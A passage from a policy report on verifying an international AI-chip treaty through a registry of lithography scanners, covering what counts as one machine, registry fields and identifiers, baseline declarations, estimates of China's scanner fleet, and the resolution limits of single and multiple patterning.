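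Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for starting the count at a visible physical event. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, a missile began to count when it first left its production plant, and a silo launcher when workers first installed and closed the silo door. Waiting until a scanner left the plant would be too late, because its builder could use it in the hall where it was assembled.

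### Records from toolmakers and their suppliers

The treaty could also require toolmakers to declare each machine they start building, with its intended class and customer. Inspectors would then know roughly how many registry entries to expect and could ask about a machine that stayed unfinished for years.

Declarations by suppliers would be a separate check. Every scanner needs one set of projection optics, so toolmakers cannot build more scanners than the number of sets delivered. Suppose Chinese optics makers declare 25 sets, enough for the five immersion scanners reportedly planned for 2026 and the 20 for 2027. If toolmakers declare 20 scanners and inspectors find three sets in storage, two sets are missing. They may have been scrapped or installed in undeclared scanners.

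Light sources could be counted in the same way, though less exactly, since plants keep spares and replace worn parts. Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for 193 nm lasers, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese maker Beijing RSLaser has a prototype laser for coarser machines, but it is generations behind what a 28 nm immersion scanner requires.

A Chinese optics maker answers to the same government as a Chinese toolmaker, so its declarations are not independent evidence. The declarations still make cheating harder, because the state would need several companies to keep consistent false records and their staff to stay silent.

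Imported parts are better evidence, and home-built scanners still seem to contain some. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, summarising a report by the technology news outlet The Information, says that some critical components of the new immersion machines come from Japan. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, so a hidden scanner would probably need imported resist. But declared scanners use the same resist, so inspectors would have to notice that a country was buying more than those scanners could use. Intermediary companies have also bought parts for the EUV project to hide the real buyer. All of these checks will weaken as China replaces its imports.

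### Nanoimprint, electron beams and X-rays

Among the tools that print without projecting light, nanoimprint is the closest to production. The tool presses a quartz template, which carries the pattern at its final size, into droplets of liquid resist. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the tool lifts the template and moves to the next field. Canon put its system on sale in 2023 and delivered one to a Texas research institute in 2024. It claims line widths of 14 nm and has reported about 80 wafers an hour from a cluster of four stations. Because the template touches the wafer, a speck of dust can damage both, and a damaged template repeats the defect in every later field. Such defects matter less for memory chips, which have spare cells, than for AI processors. Even so, the tool's fine lines and high throughput are reason enough to name nanoimprint in the treaty, especially since it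 has no projection lens for suppliers to declare.

Electron-beam writers draw the pattern directly in the resist without a mask. Laboratory writers with a single beam can draw lines under 10 nm wide, but they are extremely slow. The writing time is

time = dose × area ÷ beam current.

A sensitive resist needs about 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre. If the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer (350 square centimetres), a 10-nanoampere beam takes 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days, to write one layer.

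Multi-beam machines divide the work among thousands of beams. The Dutch company Mapper designed one with about 65,000 beams to write roughly one wafer an hour at the 28 nm node. Mapper went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. The technique succeeded commercially in mask writers, which can take hours to write a single plate.

Classic X-ray lithography uses a wavelength of around 1 nm and no lens. The operator places a full-size mask a few micrometres above the wafer, and the X-rays cast its shadow on the resist. IBM and others built experimental lines in the 1980s and 1990s, but the industry chose other methods. Substrate, an American start-up, has revived the idea. It said in 2025 that it had printed features of about 12 nm, but did not give a throughput. AI Futures Project describes this effort as more speculative than the accelerator projects.

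Accelerator light sources supply EUV light to a scanner, which still needs its mask, mirrors and stages to form a pattern. The American company xLight plans to send light from a free-electron laser into ASML machines. A project associated with Tsinghua University in Beijing uses a ring in which a laser squeezes electrons into bunches shorter than the wavelength of the light they emit. The electrons then radiate in step, so the power grows with the square of their number. The Tsinghua project has reportedly received funding for a test site. AI Futures Project thinks all of these alternatives are at an early stage. Drafters only need to make sure that a scanner still counts as EUV when its light comes from another building.

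### Setting a throughput threshold

Universities and research centres use electron-beam writers for physics and for small experimental devices. If the treaty covered every machine that can draw a 10 nm line, it would include these laboratories and gain almost nothing. A throughput threshold would separate their tools from production machines. The table applies the earlier formula, assuming 7,000 operating hours a year and, for each wafer, 14 fine layers and 60 large chips before any losses to defects.

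| Tool | Wafers per hour | Finished wafers per year | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-beam laboratory writer | 0.001 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Possible threshold | 0.1 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Mapper's design goal | 1 | 500 | 30,000 |
| Canon's nanoimprint cluster | 80 | 40,000 | 2.4 million |
| ASML's standard EUV scanner | 220 | 110,000 | 6.6 million |

A machine that could write fine enough lines at one wafer an hour could pattern 30,000 chips a year, even though that speed is far slower than an EUV scanner's. A threshold of 0.1 wafers an hour is a tenth of Mapper's goal and a hundred times the speed of the laboratory writer, so small measurement errors would not matter much.

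The threshold should apply to the combined throughput of all such tools at a site. Otherwise a state could install a hundred machines that each write 0.09 wafers an hour and declare none of them. A tool's speed depends on the resist and on how much of the wafer the pattern covers, so the treaty would have to specify a test pattern and a dose. The threshold should be based on the highest speed the hardware can reach, because an owner could slow a machine down in software before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

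The same threshold would be a mistake for EUV and immersion scanners. A home-built prototype may process only a few wafers a day in its first years, so an exemption for slow machines would keep it off the registry when the other parties know least about it. The registry should list these scanners regardless of speed, and any relief for research machines should be a separate rule in the treaty.

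## What counts as one scanner

A registry must define the physical thing that counts as one entry. For scanners, the obvious choice is a whole machine with a serial number on its nameplate, and the registry also needs a rule for which part of the machine carries the entry. A scanner can run for decades, and in that time engineers replace many of its parts and sometimes install the old ones in another machine. Without such a rule, a state could build an extra scanner from parts of declared ones and truthfully report that it had bought nothing.

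### Parts that move between machines

A scanner consists of modules, large units that engineers can replace whole. A light source feeds an illuminator, which shapes the light before it reaches the mask. Moving tables called stages carry the mask and the wafers. The projection optics sit between the stages and are lenses in a DUV machine and mirrors in an EUV one. Measuring systems keep the layers aligned, cabinets of electronics run the machine, and a frame holds the main modules in place.

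Some of these parts wear out quickly. The collector in an EUV scanner, a mirror 650 mm across that gathers light from the tin plasma, slowly loses reflectivity. Replacing it used to take as much as a week, but by 2019 it took only a little over a day, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019*. *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra* (Middleton, 2023) describes how one supplier rebuilds the module that controls gas flows into DUV scanners, and how ASML builds extra modules partly from recovered parts. Another supplier refurbishes control cabinets and sends them back into the field (Neways, *Refurbishment of ASML lithography control units*).

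To refurbish machines of the old PAS 5500 line, ASML's factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands take them fully apart into modules, then repair and reassemble them, according to ASML's *Refurbished systems*. The company now also refurbishes early machines of its NXT line, which includes immersion scanners. According to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), ASML refurbishes around 30 systems in a typical year, and it also upgrades modules from outdated models and re-uses them in newer ones. All the refurbished machines were DUV in 2023, but ASML designed its EUV machines to be modular so that it could refurbish them later.

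A test that treats a scanner as the same machine for as long as most of its parts are original would fail at the first big upgrade. Circle Economy Foundation's *Extending the Lifespan of Semiconductor Equipment Through Module Upgrades and Remanufacturing* reports that ASML can keep 40% of the original components when it upgrades a machine, replacing 30% with new modules and 30% with remanufactured ones. If each upgrade removed parts at random, 16% of the original machine would remain after two upgrades and about 6% after three.

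The model name is no more reliable, because upgrades can change a machine's performance. ASML says in eTesters' *DUV Lithography Systems* that it sells packages that can bring any NXT machine up to the latest technology. ASML's 2022 EUV roadmap lists one high-numerical-aperture model at 150 wafers an hour as first built and 190 with planned upgrades.

The remaining option is to use serial numbers. ASML's refurbishment pages don't list which modules have their own, so drafters would have to ask the manufacturers and require a permanent mark where none exists. They shouldn't rely on resellers to keep track of a machine's identity. For example, Moov, an online marketplace for chipmaking equipment, lists a used 248 nm stepper, an older type of machine that exposes a whole field at once. The listing has a product ID but gives the year of manufacture and working condition as unknown.

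### Four ways to count

The simplest rule would count frames, with the nameplate as proof of identity. The treaty could instead count sets of projection optics, or any set of modules that someone could assemble into a working scanner, even if no one has. Or it could register each frame and track a short list of key modules by serial number.

The table applies these rules to four cases. In the first, engineers move the lens of a declared scanner to a frame with no registry entry. In the second, they take the working lens from one broken declared machine and fit it to another.

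| Case | Frame | Projection optics | Any workable set | Frame and key modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens moves to an unlisted frame | Old entry stays; new scanner missed unless the state declares its frame | Entry follows the lens | Still one scanner | New frame gets an entry; old one stays, marked as lacking optics |
| Two broken machines become one | Two entries | Two entries, including the broken lens | One scanner | Two entries, one marked as lacking working optics |
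| Scanner built from spares | Missed if the spare frame has no nameplate | Already counted, as a lens | Counted before assembly | Lens already on the module list; new entry once it joins a frame |
| Upgrade changes the model name | Same entry | Same entry unless the lens changes | Same count | Same entry, with the new name added |

Counting frames makes inspections easy, because an inspector only has to find the machine and read its plate. It also works well when scanners are upgraded. But inspectors can't tell much from the frame about what a scanner can print. A state could move the optics from a declared scanner to an unmarked frame in a hidden hall. Inspectors would still find the declared frame with the right number on it, so the registry would look correct. The state would still need to make or obtain the unmarked frame and the other modules.

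Counting optics would expose this trick if inspectors could check that the lens was still there. But the optics sit deep inside the machine, so inspectors might have to open it and stop production to read a number on them. A standard EUV scanner running at 220 wafers an hour would lose almost 5,300 wafer exposures for each day it was stopped. The rule would also count a spare lens in a crate as a scanner. And if a plant replaced a damaged lens, the registry would close one entry and open another, even though the same machine was still printing the same chips in the same place.

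Counting workable sets comes closest to measuring what a state could do. If the modules are all compatible, the number of scanners is

scanners = min(frames, sets of optics, light sources, sets of stages, …),

because a state runs out of scanners when it runs out of any one module. A site with 10 frames, 12 sets of optics, 15 light sources and 11 sets of stages could assemble 10 scanners. One more frame would make it 11.

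To use this formula, inspectors would have to count every module, know which ones fit together, and decide which broken ones an engineer could repair. An owner could then lower the count by calling a working light source defective. Because ASML's factories hold modules for new machines, repairs and refurbishment, the Netherlands would have to declare scanners that nobody had built, and the number would change with every delivery from a supplier.

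Tracking key modules as well as frames avoids most of these problems but requires more paperwork. The registry will overcount when two broken machines are combined into one, because the empty frame stays on the list. Overcounting is safer than missing a scanner, and an owner who wants the entry removed can have the frame eliminated. In rare cases, a frame may crack and engineers may move everything on it to a new one. The registry then shows a new scanner although almost nothing has changed, which a note linking the two entries would fix.

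### What missile treaties counted

START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, needed a rule for what counted as one missile. The United States kept its missiles in separate stages, each with its own motor. Article III of the treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists) counts the first stage of such a missile as the whole missile. A first stage therefore counted even with nothing on top of it, and an upper stage stored separately did not.

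The Soviet Union kept nearly all its land-based missiles assembled inside launch canisters, and the treaty counted each of those missiles in its canister. According to the American commentary in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the rules reflected how missiles were maintained, stored and transported. A scanner treaty could likewise follow how the industry handles its machines. That would favour counting an installed scanner by its frame and keeping a separate record for optics in transit or storage.

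The first-stage rule supports counting scanners by a single part, but it doesn't settle which part. A missile's first stage is large and hard to overlook, and it also does much to determine what the missile can do. Under the treaty's definitions, which FAS also hosts, a change of 5% or more in the first stage's diameter was enough to make a missile a new type. In a scanner, the frame is easier to inspect but the optics are a better guide to capability, so choosing one part means giving up one of these advantages.

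Missiles also don't go through decades of repairs that move their stages into other missiles. When the United States did re-use old stages in its STARS test rocket, the negotiators needed a special provision. STARS had the first two stages of a retired Polaris missile and a new third-stage motor, and the parties agreed that it was not a Polaris. Scanner makers re-use modules every week, so negotiating an exception for each case would be impractical.

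Two other START provisions would work well for scanners. START counted each deployed launcher as containing a missile even when the missile was out, and it did not count a missile a second time if it had been removed from its launcher but was still at the same base. A scanner registry could treat a listed frame as complete while its optics are away for repair, and record the optics under that frame so that nobody counts them as another machine.

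The treaty also restricted where the Soviet Union could separate the stages of missiles that it normally kept assembled. If a first stage turned up on its own anywhere else, every missile of that type would from then on count as one kept in stages, unless the parties agreed otherwise (FAS hosts the commentary on this clause). The AI treaty could similarly allow loose optics only at declared fabs, repair centres and factories. If inspectors found a set anywhere else, all of that state's loose optics of the same type would count as scanners until it explained the find. This would discourage states from scattering spare lenses across warehouses, though the penalty might be too harsh for a shipping error.

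### Guns and aircraft

United States firearms law also regulates one part as if it were the whole. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, is a firearm even when sold separately, so manufacturers must mark it with a serial number. Some companies sold unfinished frames and kits without serial numbers, reasoning that these were not yet firearms. Police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

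In 2022 the US firearms bureau, the ATF, extended its rules to kits and unfinished frames that someone could "readily" complete. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed this for at least some products. Its main example was a kit that someone who had never seen it made into a pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court accepted that other kits might need too much work to count, and left those cases for later.

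In 2026 a federal judge in Texas found that the rule violated the constitutional right to bear arms, as Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports. The judge's injunction protects one company and the members of a gun-rights group, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally…* (2026). The constitutional finding has no bearing on a treaty between states, but the vagueness of "readily" does. Knighton (2026) raises that problem in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, written for a gun-rights website. Assembling a scanner takes specialists, so inspectors could not settle an argument about the word with a 21-minute test, which is another reason to tie the registry entry to a physical event such as installing the optics.

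US federal law on machine guns comes closer to counting workable sets. Its definition, quoted in AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026), includes "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" if one person possesses or controls the parts. AmmoLand, which opposes gun control, objects that officials could use this wording against people who own parts kits. A fab that keeps many spare parts could raise a similar objection. A narrow version would still be useful for scanners. If a state kept a frame and matching optics at separate sites to avoid a registry entry, inspectors could count them as one machine because the state controlled both.

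Aviation is the best precedent for tracking modules. Under the Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol, an international registry records financial claims on airframes separately from claims on larger aircraft engines, and identifies each airframe or engine by its manufacturer's serial number. When an airline moves an engine to another aircraft, a lender's claim on the engine moves with it. A scanner registry could likewise keep a separate record for a scanner's optics, which would stay with them when they move to another frame.

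In the aviation registry, a lender registers an engine to protect its claim against other creditors, whereas a state that hides a scanner gains by keeping it off the registry. The aviation registry also doesn't need to show which engine is on which wing. A scanner registry would have to link each set of optics to a frame or a storage site, because a missing link would alert inspectors to a hidden machine.

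### The cost of tracking modules

The best rule is to give each scanner frame one registry entry and track a few modules. The projection optics should be the first of these. The light source is a weaker candidate but still worth tracking as a unit, excluding its collector and other parts that wear out. Tracking gas modules and control cabinets would generate many reports and reveal very little. For a home-built scanner, the national authority would have to assign the frame number and mark the optics itself.

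Tracking two modules on each of the estimated 1,950 EUV and immersion scanners would add 3,900 module records, plus those for spares. Suppose checking the modules takes another quarter of an inspector-day per machine each year, and one machine in ten has a listed module replaced each year, with a day of follow-up each time. The yearly total would rise from about 1,800 inspector-days to 2,500, or from 18 inspectors to 25. Checking the modules on only one machine in five would reduce the total to about 2,100 inspector-days.

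Hiring seven more inspectors is a modest expense when a single hidden immersion scanner might make hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year. Getting access to the optics will probably be harder. Owners won't want inspectors to open a working scanner, so most checks would have to wait until the owner's engineers open it for maintenance. Until then, a test exposure could show that the scanner still had working optics, but not that they were the same ones.

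## What each entry records and how the first list is made

An inspector must be able to use an entry to find the scanner, confirm that it is the right one and learn who decides what it prints. No treaty draft lists the fields for a scanner, so the nine in the table are inferred from registries of ships and missiles and from the AI-chip register that Scher and colleagues drafted. Each entry would also link to separate records for the scanner's optics and light source, and to data on what the scanner can print.

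| Field | Violation it helps reveal | Who knows the true value | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and model | Declaring an immersion scanner as a dry one | Maker, operator's engineers | Keep the old nameplate after an upgrade |
| Maker's serial number | Leaving a delivered scanner off the list | Maker, service engineers | Fit the plate of a scrapped machine |
| Treaty identifier | Using one entry to cover two scanners | Treaty body | Copy the mark onto a second frame |
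| Site and position | Moving a scanner to a hidden fab | Operator, service engineers | Put a different machine in the listed bay |
| Legal owner | Selling a scanner without reporting it | Buyer, seller, lenders | Leave the old owner's name on the papers |
| Operator | Lending a scanner to a company that may not make AI chips | Plant staff, service engineers | Name a subsidiary that employs no engineers |
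| Ultimate controller | Splitting one group's scanners among companies that look unrelated | The group's directors, sometimes its banks | Use nominee shareholders |
| Date of installation | Running a scanner for months before declaring it | Maker's installation team, operator | Give a later date |
| Status | Printing wafers on a scanner declared idle | Operator | Switch it off before the inspection |

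For an imported scanner, the maker has its own record of the model, serial number and installation date, so lying about these is risky. Outsiders know much less about who controls the operator or whether the scanner ran last month.

Even a genuine nameplate may not reflect later upgrades. Chinese fabs have upgraded the stages, optics and sensors of older immersion scanners without going through ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which cites the Financial Times. The model field also needs the maker's exact name for the model. Published estimates of China's fleet refer to the "NXT:1980i", but Tom's Hardware points out that ASML has never made a scanner with that name. The label probably covers both the original 1980Di and the faster 1980Fi.

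The entry below is invented, including the companies and all the numbers except the model name.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Treaty identifier | 1004170 |
| Maker and model | ASML TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi |
| Maker's serial number | 58213 |
| Site and position | Fab 2, Port Alder, State A; hall B, bay 14 |
| Legal owner | Alder Equipment Leasing |
| Operator | Port Alder Semiconductor |
| Ultimate controller | Northgate Group, which holds 60% of the operator |
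| Date of installation | 14 May 2024 |
| Status | Running on 1 January 2028 |
| Linked modules | Projection optics P-3308; light source L-7121 |

### Marks that identify a machine

The maker and its engineers already use the serial number, so the treaty body can match it to a sale. But two makers might use the same number, a refurbisher might fit a new plate, and a home-built scanner may have no number until the national authority assigns one. The registry therefore needs its own number for each tool, which stays with the frame for life.

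Ships already have permanent identifiers. In 1987 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a scheme that gives each ship a seven-digit number, and in 1996 it made the scheme compulsory for most large merchant ships. A ship keeps its number when it changes name, flag or owner, and no other ship receives the number later. To check a number, a clerk multiplies the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively and adds the results. The sum must end in the seventh digit. The invented identifier above follows the same rule, since 7 + 0 + 0 + 16 + 3 + 14 = 40 and its last digit is 0. This check catches most typing errors but doesn't stop forgery, and some tankers evading sanctions have sailed under the numbers of scrapped ships.

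New START, which expired in February 2026, required a unique identifier on every long-range missile and heavy bomber it covered. Each side marked its weapons with production numbers, told the other side which numbers were at which base, and let inspectors read them. Inspectors could therefore detect a missile that belonged at another base, which they would miss by counting alone if the total was right. An inspector could check a hall of identical lithography scanners the same way.

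The scanner registry should use both the maker's number and the treaty's. An inspector should watch the owner fix the treaty mark to the frame. A plain plate is easy to copy, but Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag for missiles that is very hard to reproduce because it is made of clear resin with reflective particles scattered through it at random. A similar tag might work on a scanner if the maker accepted the material in a clean room.

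### Why owner and operator are separate fields

In the invented entry, a leasing company owns the scanner and a chipmaker runs it. A single field for owner and operator would miss some transfers. If it named the leasing company, the chipmaker could hand the scanner to another tenant of the same building, and the entry would stay the same. If it named the chipmaker, the leasing company could sell the scanner to a foreign buyer, who might later have the right to take it away, and inspectors would see no change.

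Each entry should record an ultimate controller as well as an operator, mainly because of joint ventures. For example, TSMC owns 70% of the ESMC plant in Dresden, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The entry would list ESMC as the operator and TSMC as the ultimate controller. If two partners each held half of a venture and neither could decide alone, the entry should name both as controllers.

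Subsidiaries cause more trouble, because export controls often restrict companies by name and a subsidiary can have a different name. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, finds that Chinese companies use "entity obfuscation" to keep buying restricted technology. A registry would make this harder to hide if the national authority had to name who controls each operator and inspectors could check this against company records and staff interviews.

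The same committee describes most of China's chip industry as overtly state-owned. If the registry traced every chain of ownership to the top, hundreds of entries would name the Chinese state as ultimate controller, and inspectors would learn nothing from that field. It would be more useful to name the highest company or agency that directs the operator's production and to note the state's shareholding separately.

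Companies need permanent numbers as well. The IMO gives one number to a ship's registered owner and another to the company that manages the ship. In the scanner registry, a company number would prevent two English spellings of a Chinese company's name from looking like two companies.

Even if every name and location in the registry is correct, a chipmaker could cheat by trucking half-finished wafers between fabs, so that a plant declared for older chips prints the critical layers of AI chips. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) reports that the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) warns of this in the study that produced the estimate of 343 immersion scanners in China. Inspectors would need records of the wafers to detect these transfers.

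### The baseline declaration

For the baseline declaration, every state should list its covered tools as of the same date. Otherwise a scanner that moved from one country to another could appear on both lists or on neither. States should also submit their lists before they see what evidence the treaty body has. A state that knew which machines others had already traced could declare those and leave out the rest.

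The treaty body would then match the lists against other records, starting with the makers' shipment records. Serial numbers are much better for this than totals, because adding up sales over the years would count a refurbished machine twice, while a serial number would link its two sales. Eight of the 121 lithography systems that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026 were refurbished, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

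If a number appears only in the maker's records, the owner may have scrapped the scanner, sold it abroad or hidden it. If it appears only on the state's list, the scanner may have come through a dealer, or a clerk may have mistyped the number.

Published customs data are not detailed enough to settle such cases. The South China Morning Post (2023) reported that China imported $626 million worth of lithography machines from the Netherlands in July 2023. At ASML's average prices for 2025, that would buy about seven immersion scanners or more than 40 machines of the 248 nm class. The treaty should give inspectors access to the papers that customs offices hold for each shipment.

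Export licences name the buyer and the intended use, but they don't go back far enough. The Netherlands began licensing the NXT:1970i and 1980i only on 7 September 2024, as TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* notes. If imports ran at an even pace through 2024 and into 2026, around 200 of the 343 scanners in the CTS estimate had reached China by then. A company may also hold a licence for a scanner it never delivers, and the licence doesn't show how the buyer uses a scanner after delivery. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* claims that Chinese firms stockpile scanners licensed for older chips or divert them to more advanced production.

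Service records are probably the best check because they show where a scanner was long after its sale. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper on the lithography loophole, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do it on site. @lithos_graphein, an anonymous author who claims 30 years in the field, writes in *Lithography War* (2026) that the scanners also generate data that even the fabs running them can't see. Those data might show whether a scanner declared idle had been printing.

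US export policy could eliminate this check. The Dutch government was still allowing repairs in China in April 2026, according to Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. The Senate version of the MATCH Act would end servicing of the immersion scanners already there. If that version became law and a treaty followed some years later, ASML's records would be out of date, and the engineers who knew the machines best would work for Chinese companies.

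Scher and colleagues propose a similar mix of mandatory reporting and outside evidence for existing AI chips, and add state intelligence and challenge inspections.

The treaty body would ask the state concerned to explain each difference. The state could answer with export papers for a scanner it had sold, or by showing inspectors the frame of one it had retired. It should be free to correct its list without penalty during this period, because a national authority that collects data from dozens of companies for the first time will make honest mistakes. The treaty body would then freeze the list, marking any unresolved differences as disputed so that they don't delay the whole registry. After that, nobody could edit the original, and states would report changes separately. If a scanner was in the country on the baseline date but is missing from the frozen list, that would be evidence of a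 violation.

A state might also declare scanners that don't exist, especially if the treaty based production limits on existing capacity. Inspectors should therefore see every frame in the first round of visits, even if they only check samples later.

### The competing counts of China's fleet

The published counts of China's scanners show how much this comparison would have to resolve. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the CTS total of 343 consists of about 270 scanners of the NXT:1980i family, 28 more advanced ones and about 45 older ones. The total covers imports by Chinese-owned fabs up to March 2026, including any machines the fabs had since retired or re-exported. Nick Brown, who wrote the study with Saif Khan, says in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that they estimated the installed base and the rate of imports.

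News reports differ on what the study contains. Lianhe Zaobao identifies the 28 advanced scanners as NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i models, while Tom's Hardware lists them as 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. Tom's Hardware also gives a total of 296 advanced scanners, but its own figures add up to 298.

@lithos_graphein puts the number of immersion scanners in operation in China at an estimated 350. That is very close to 343, but one figure is a total of imports and the other is a number of working machines, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The number that China would have to declare is

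scanners in China = 343 + imports by foreign-owned fabs + imports since March 2026 + scanners from dealers and other makers − re-exports − scrapped scanners.

Foreign-owned fabs in China include SK Hynix's memory plant in Wuxi and TSMC's plant in Nanjing. ASML's accounts give only a rough upper limit on recent imports of immersion scanners. The company earned about €8.4 billion from equipment in the third quarter of 2026, including €1.9 billion (23%) from China. If Chinese buyers had spent all of that on immersion scanners at the 2025 average price, they would have bought 24. The true number is probably lower, since they also buy dry scanners. Chinese-made machines would be in addition to these imports. Reuters, citing The Information, names SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the chipmakers due to receive the Chinese-made machines in 2026.

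ASML's head in China gave a much larger figure in November 2023, saying the company had almost 1,400 machines installed there, according to TMTPost (2023). Most of the gap comes from that figure's wider scope, which covers dry scanners and foreign-owned fabs and may also include tools that measure and inspect wafers.

The two counts also have different dates. The 1,400 is for the end of 2023, but the 343 immersion scanners include about 179 that CTS dates to 2024 and 2025. Without those, at most 164 remain, which is about 12% of the 1,400 rather than a quarter.

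Another large number was a mistake. News reports in 2023 said that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025, but ASML later said this was a mistranslation of its target for yearly worldwide production capacity (Tom's Hardware, *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*, 2023).

Estimates that agree may not be independent. The American Enterprise Institute paper estimates that ASML sold about 90 immersion scanners to China in 2024, multiplying worldwide sales of 129 by a Chinese share of 70%. CTS also arrives at about 90 for that year, but if both relied on the same sales shares, their agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

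Small errors in these counts could matter a great deal. CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i in a well-equipped Chinese fab could support more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C. The seven-scanner difference between counts of 343 and 350 could therefore represent 700,000 chips a year, compared with the 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025.

Only the owners can report, for the whole fleet, which scanners are running, which are in storage and which they have stripped for parts, and better estimates won't change that. A declaration would tie each answer to a particular machine. If China declared 360 ASML immersion scanners and ASML's records showed 375 deliveries to the country, inspectors would have 15 serial numbers to ask about, along with the name of each scanner's first buyer and the date of its last service.

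## Recording what a scanner can print

A serial number identifies a scanner but doesn't show what it can print. A node, such as 7 nm, describes a whole production line in which the scanner is only one machine, so a field for the finest node a scanner can make would not describe the scanner alone.

To go from 28 nm to 7 nm chips on the same immersion scanner, a plant needs new masks, a resist that holds finer lines, tools that deposit films a few atoms thick, etchers that stop at the right depth, and instruments that can measure the result. That is why the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US export-control agency, put many etching, deposition and cleaning tools in the same rule as scanners when it tightened its controls in October 2023. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) estimated that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make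 nothing finer than 90 nm chips.

The node also depends on how many defective chips the owner will accept. Suppose a process has 40 difficult exposures. Two-thirds of the chips survive if each exposure ruins 1% of them, but only a fifth survive if each ruins 4%. A company with competitors would say that a plant with the higher loss can't make that node, but a state that wanted AI chips at any price might accept that loss.

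A plant can even start producing at a new node without any change to its scanners. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, report that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, because the government told it to. Hua Hong could then use its existing scanners to make chips that it couldn't make before.

Inspectors need to know the scanner's speed and how many exposures the process requires per wafer, because a plant's maximum output depends on both.

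### The limit of a single exposure

Engineers estimate the finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure with the formula

R = k × λ ÷ NA.

R is the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The process factor k covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the light. Lower values of k are harder to achieve. The pitch, which is the width of one line plus one gap, is twice R.

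λ ÷ NA is 143 nm for an immersion scanner (193 ÷ 1.35) and 41 nm for a standard EUV scanner (13.5 ÷ 0.33).

For a dense pattern in one exposure, k can't go below 0.25. The lines on a mask split the light into separate beams, and finer lines send the beams further apart. The lens has to catch at least two beams to form an image. At k = 0.25, two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens, and any finer pattern would send one outside it. The limit is therefore about 36 nm for immersion and 10 nm for EUV.

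According to Tom's Hardware, the NXT:1980i prints 38 nm lines, which works out to a k1 factor of 0.27. Better resists or masks can therefore barely improve what immersion scanners print in a single exposure. A standard EUV scanner prints 13 nm lines, which corresponds to a factor of 0.32, so EUV has a little more room to improve.

### Doubling and quadrupling the pattern

A chipmaker can get past this limit by printing the pattern in two halves. It prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, etches them into a hard film, coats the wafer again and prints a second set of lines in the gaps, which reduces the pitch to 40 nm. But if the lines and gaps are each meant to be 20 nm wide and the second set lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm.

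Self-aligned double patterning avoids this error because it makes all the lines from one exposure:

1. The scanner prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etcher trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers them with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. An etcher removes the film from the tops of the lines and the floor between them, which leaves a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every line.
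4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Two spacers remain for each one, at a pitch of 40 nm.

For self-aligned quadruple patterning, the chipmaker transfers the spacer pattern into the layer below, uses the resulting lines as new temporary lines, and repeats the last three steps with a thinner film. This reduces the pitch to 20 nm, although the scanner has printed nothing finer than an 80 nm pitch.

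The thickness of the film, rather than the scanner, now sets the distance between lines. But a circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the chipmaker has to cut them with further exposures, and use others to make the holes that connect one layer to the next. The cuts and holes have to land on the right line. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the edge of a cut should land in the middle of a gap. It can miss by only a quarter of the pitch before it damages the next line or leaves part of its own line uncut. That margin is 20 nm at a pitch of 80 nm but only 8 nm at a pitch of 32 nm, and it has to cover overlay error as well as errors in the mask, the spacers and the size of the cut.

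Overlay therefore sets the practical limit on multi-patterning. Extra steps can divide the pitch again, but each division shrinks the margin for placing the cuts, while the scanner's overlay stays the same.

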